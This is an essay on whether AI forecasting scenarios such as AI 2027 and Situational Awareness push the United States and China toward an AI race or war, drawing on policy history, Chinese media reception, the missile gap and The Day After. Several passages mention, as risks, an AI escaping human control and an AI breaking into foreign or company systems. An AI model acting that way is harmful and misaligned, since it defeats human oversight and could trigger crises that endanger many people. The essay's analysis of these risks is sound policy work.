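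Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt warned that America was unprepared. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chip exports in October 2022, 20 months before *Situational Awareness* and 30 months before *AI 2027*. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a shift in 2021 and 2022 from worrying about anyone misusing advanced AI to worrying about China reaching AGI first.

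The belief that AGI would bring a decisive advantage therefore probably influenced American policy, but through earlier reports and the people who later worked in government. Transformer calls *Situational Awareness* widely read but does not connect it to any particular policy. The Transformer article is also based on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent critics.

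### A race for what?

Officials can talk about an AI "race" without believing that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of Chinese. Selling advanced chips to China makes sense in a race for customers, but much less sense in a race for a decisive weapon. A race for customers also gives countries no reason to bomb a rival's data centres.

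Talk of a race for customers can still do harm. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that politicians and companies use it to resist safety rules. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, said that America would beat China through innovation, not "European-style regulations". Weaker rules could make accidents more likely, and an AI that broke into foreign systems could start a crisis even if nobody had planned an attack.

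*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) attacks stories about AGI, naming both *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Lindsay, a security scholar at Georgia Tech, points out that defence contractors benefit from the prospect of a Chinese victory. City Journal makes nearly the opposite complaint, that activists use such predictions to push for sweeping regulation. Both may be right about who benefits, but the predictions could be true or false either way. Lindsay also put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero, which is much harder to defend after AI's progress in 2026.

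### Is China racing to AGI?

In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in 2025 that China was not racing to build AGI. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and the government mainly wanted businesses to adopt AI to help the economy. There was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They wrote that the race to AGI was between American companies, with the threat of Chinese AGI as the excuse.

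Chinese policy since then gives them some support. China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for it. The government also hasn't moved to centralise compute. A secret project wouldn't appear in published plans, but one as large as the project in *AI 2027* would need a big share of China's chips, and the companies that lost them would notice.

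Scholars in Hong Kong and experts in mainland China have also criticised the framing of AI development as a race. Babic and Wong (2026), who both teach at the University of Hong Kong, call the "AI race" a misnomer in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

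In July 2025, the White House published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance". At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is only one person's complaint, reported by an American researcher who was there. But the prophecy could plausibly come true this way, if American talk of a race causes China's more cautious officials to lose the argument and China speeds up as a result.

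*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, *Lawfare*, 2026) argues that there is no race and that it wouldn't be worth running. The second claim could be true even if the first is false. For example, if China were racing to build an AI that nobody could control, American leaders would gain nothing by building one first.

### How Chinese readers received the forecasts

The best evidence on readers in China is AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), which examined 61 Chinese articles and posts about *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy* and an essay by Dario Amodei. Coverage of *AI 2027* probably reached over a million readers, and coverage of *Situational Awareness* reached hundreds of thousands. About 85% of the articles and posts took no position. State-affiliated interest was slight, though a state media outlet covered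 *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*.

Only about 26 of the 61 sources (43%) mentioned competition between the United States and China. The figure was 60% for *AI 2027*, but one popular account removed everything about China from the timeline of the scenario it published. The original works are freely available in China, so the writers and editors were probably censoring themselves.

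Many Chinese readers therefore learned about an AI that escapes human control but not about an American government trying to win. This could have a very different effect from the full story. RAND's model of two countries choosing their pace helps to show why. With the numbers used earlier, a country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is above 2 ÷ c, where c is the harm from the catastrophes that racing might cause.

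Suppose a reader is 70% confident in the rival and thinks c is 3. Restraint requires 67% confidence, so the reader favours it. A story about a ruthless rival might reduce that confidence to 40%, and the reader would then prefer to race. But if the same story also convinced the reader that c was 10, restraint would require only 20% confidence, and the reader would still favour it. A Chinese article that describes the danger but not the rivalry should therefore encourage restraint. An American official who remembers only the rivalry would be more inclined to race.

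However, Chinese media don't reveal what Chinese leaders think. Officials can read the original works or have analysts summarise them. Some Chinese readers have also reacted as the critics fear. In a discussion of *AI 2027* on Zhihu, a popular question-and-answer site, many commenters objected to its portrayal of China, and a few wanted their government to take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States.

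Proposals to use force may be more provocative than scenarios, as the hostile Chinese coverage of Jacob Stokes's report on striking data centres suggests. Export controls matter even more because they do immediate damage. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which tighter American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. China could respond this way to losing its chips even if no Chinese official had read an AI forecast.

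### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap". Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In February 1960, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140–200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. By September 1961, better intelligence, including satellite photographs, had reduced the estimate to 10–25. The true number was probably about four, and America was well ahead.

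John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. His administration soon learned that the gap probably didn't exist, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 the administration announced that the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union. A year later Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, probably in part to make up for Soviet weakness.

Critics of the AI race see the same pattern in claims that China is racing to AGI. The comparison partly supports their case, because a false belief about a rival helped justify a build-up, which gave the rival more reason to catch up. But the belief came from intelligence estimates, a political campaign and the rival's own bluffing, not from fiction. The build-up also continued after officials knew the truth, so the mistake can't have been its only cause.

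Satellite photographs gave the United States a reliable count of Soviet missile launchers, which helped correct the mistaken belief in a missile gap. Satellites can't photograph algorithms, so a mistaken belief about Chinese AI might last much longer.

### "The Day After"

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war and its effects on people in Kansas and Missouri. President Ronald Reagan, who had seen it a month earlier, wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles, and admirers of the film often give it some of the credit.

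The film's influence is hard to separate from everything else that happened in those four years. Reagan already hated nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev didn't come to power until 1985. In the same diary entry, Reagan concluded that America needed both a deterrent and an end to the danger of nuclear war. Within days of the broadcast, new American missiles began arriving in West Germany. Polls taken before and after the broadcast found little change in viewers' opinions on nuclear policy.

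Still, the film gave nobody a reason to think a nuclear war was worth fighting. It didn't make clear who fired first, and it showed no winner. *AI 2027* is more ambiguous. In one ending the race kills almost everyone, but in the other the President gambles on racing and America wins. A reader who wants to race could find encouragement in the second ending. How a story ends probably matters more than whether it contains a race.

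### Would silence be safer?

Defenders of scenarios reply that if one country really is about to dominate another, Fearon's commitment problem exists whether or not anyone writes about it. But leaders act on what they believe. Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments may be less likely to start a preventive war over superintelligence while they dismiss it as science fiction. The same disbelief could also leave them unprepared for an AI that escapes control.

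Silence might therefore have reduced the risk of an attack when few officials took superintelligence seriously. It protects much less now that AI solves famous mathematical problems and breaks into company networks, because leaders are likely to notice what AI can do. If they haven't thought about a rival's fears beforehand, they will have to do so in a crisis.

Writing a scenario can also reveal that a policy makes no sense. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (Turner and Kokotajlo, 2025) uses the plan to "beat China" as an example. It quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what America would do with a one-year lead in AGI after China had declared an emergency and started to catch up. America could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China its AI or simply enjoy a year of fast growth, but an official who doesn't know what America would do with the lead doesn't yet have a reason to race for it.

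When writers at the AI Futures Project tried to describe a pause agreed by America and China, they realised that much of the technology to verify it didn't exist. They added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it, and made it a higher priority in their policy work. In the resulting scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two countries make a verified deal early on, and superintelligence arrives only after a decade of caution. Running role-play games also made the facilitators of Intelligence Rising much more worried about a war over AI.

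But these people spent months or years working through the consequences. A busy official who reads a two-page summary may remember little except that China is close behind. Authors could reduce this danger by making the case for a deal in the summary as well as the full text.

Even if scenarios do make a race more likely, they could still make war less likely. Suppose that without them the chance of a race is 50%, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in war. The overall chance of war from a race is then 5%. If scenarios raise the chance of a race to 60% but teach governments enough to cut the chance that it ends in war to 8%, the result is

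0.60 × 0.08 = 0.048,

or slightly less than before. If they cut that chance only to 9%, the result is 5.4%, and they have done more harm than good. Nobody knows the real figures, so the charge could be right about how people react to the scenarios and wrong about the effect on war.

### What would settle the question

No published experiment seems to have tested whether reading *AI 2027* or a similar scenario makes officials more willing to race or attack. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercises, players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive measures. But they chose their own beliefs, so players who were already hawkish may have been more likely to expect a lasting advantage.

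A proper test would randomly assign people to four groups. Three would read versions of the same scenario, in which America wins the race, the race kills everyone, or the race ends in a deal. The fourth would read about something else. The researchers would then ask everyone about a pause, export controls and a strike on Chinese data centres, and ask again several months later to see whether any effect lasted. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in support for a strike from 30% to 40%, they would need about 350 people in each group, or 1,400 in all. That is feasible with the public but very hard with senior officials, so congressional staff and military students might be the best compromise. A Chinese version of the test would be just as important.

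An experiment still couldn't show what influenced a real decision. Historians would need briefing papers and minutes from both governments to learn that. If American officials cited a scenario when they rejected a pause, and Chinese officials then cited that rejection when they decided to race, the charge would be largely proved. If Chinese officials mainly cited chip controls, or what American AI could already do, the scenarios would have mattered much less. Most of these documents will probably stay secret for decades.
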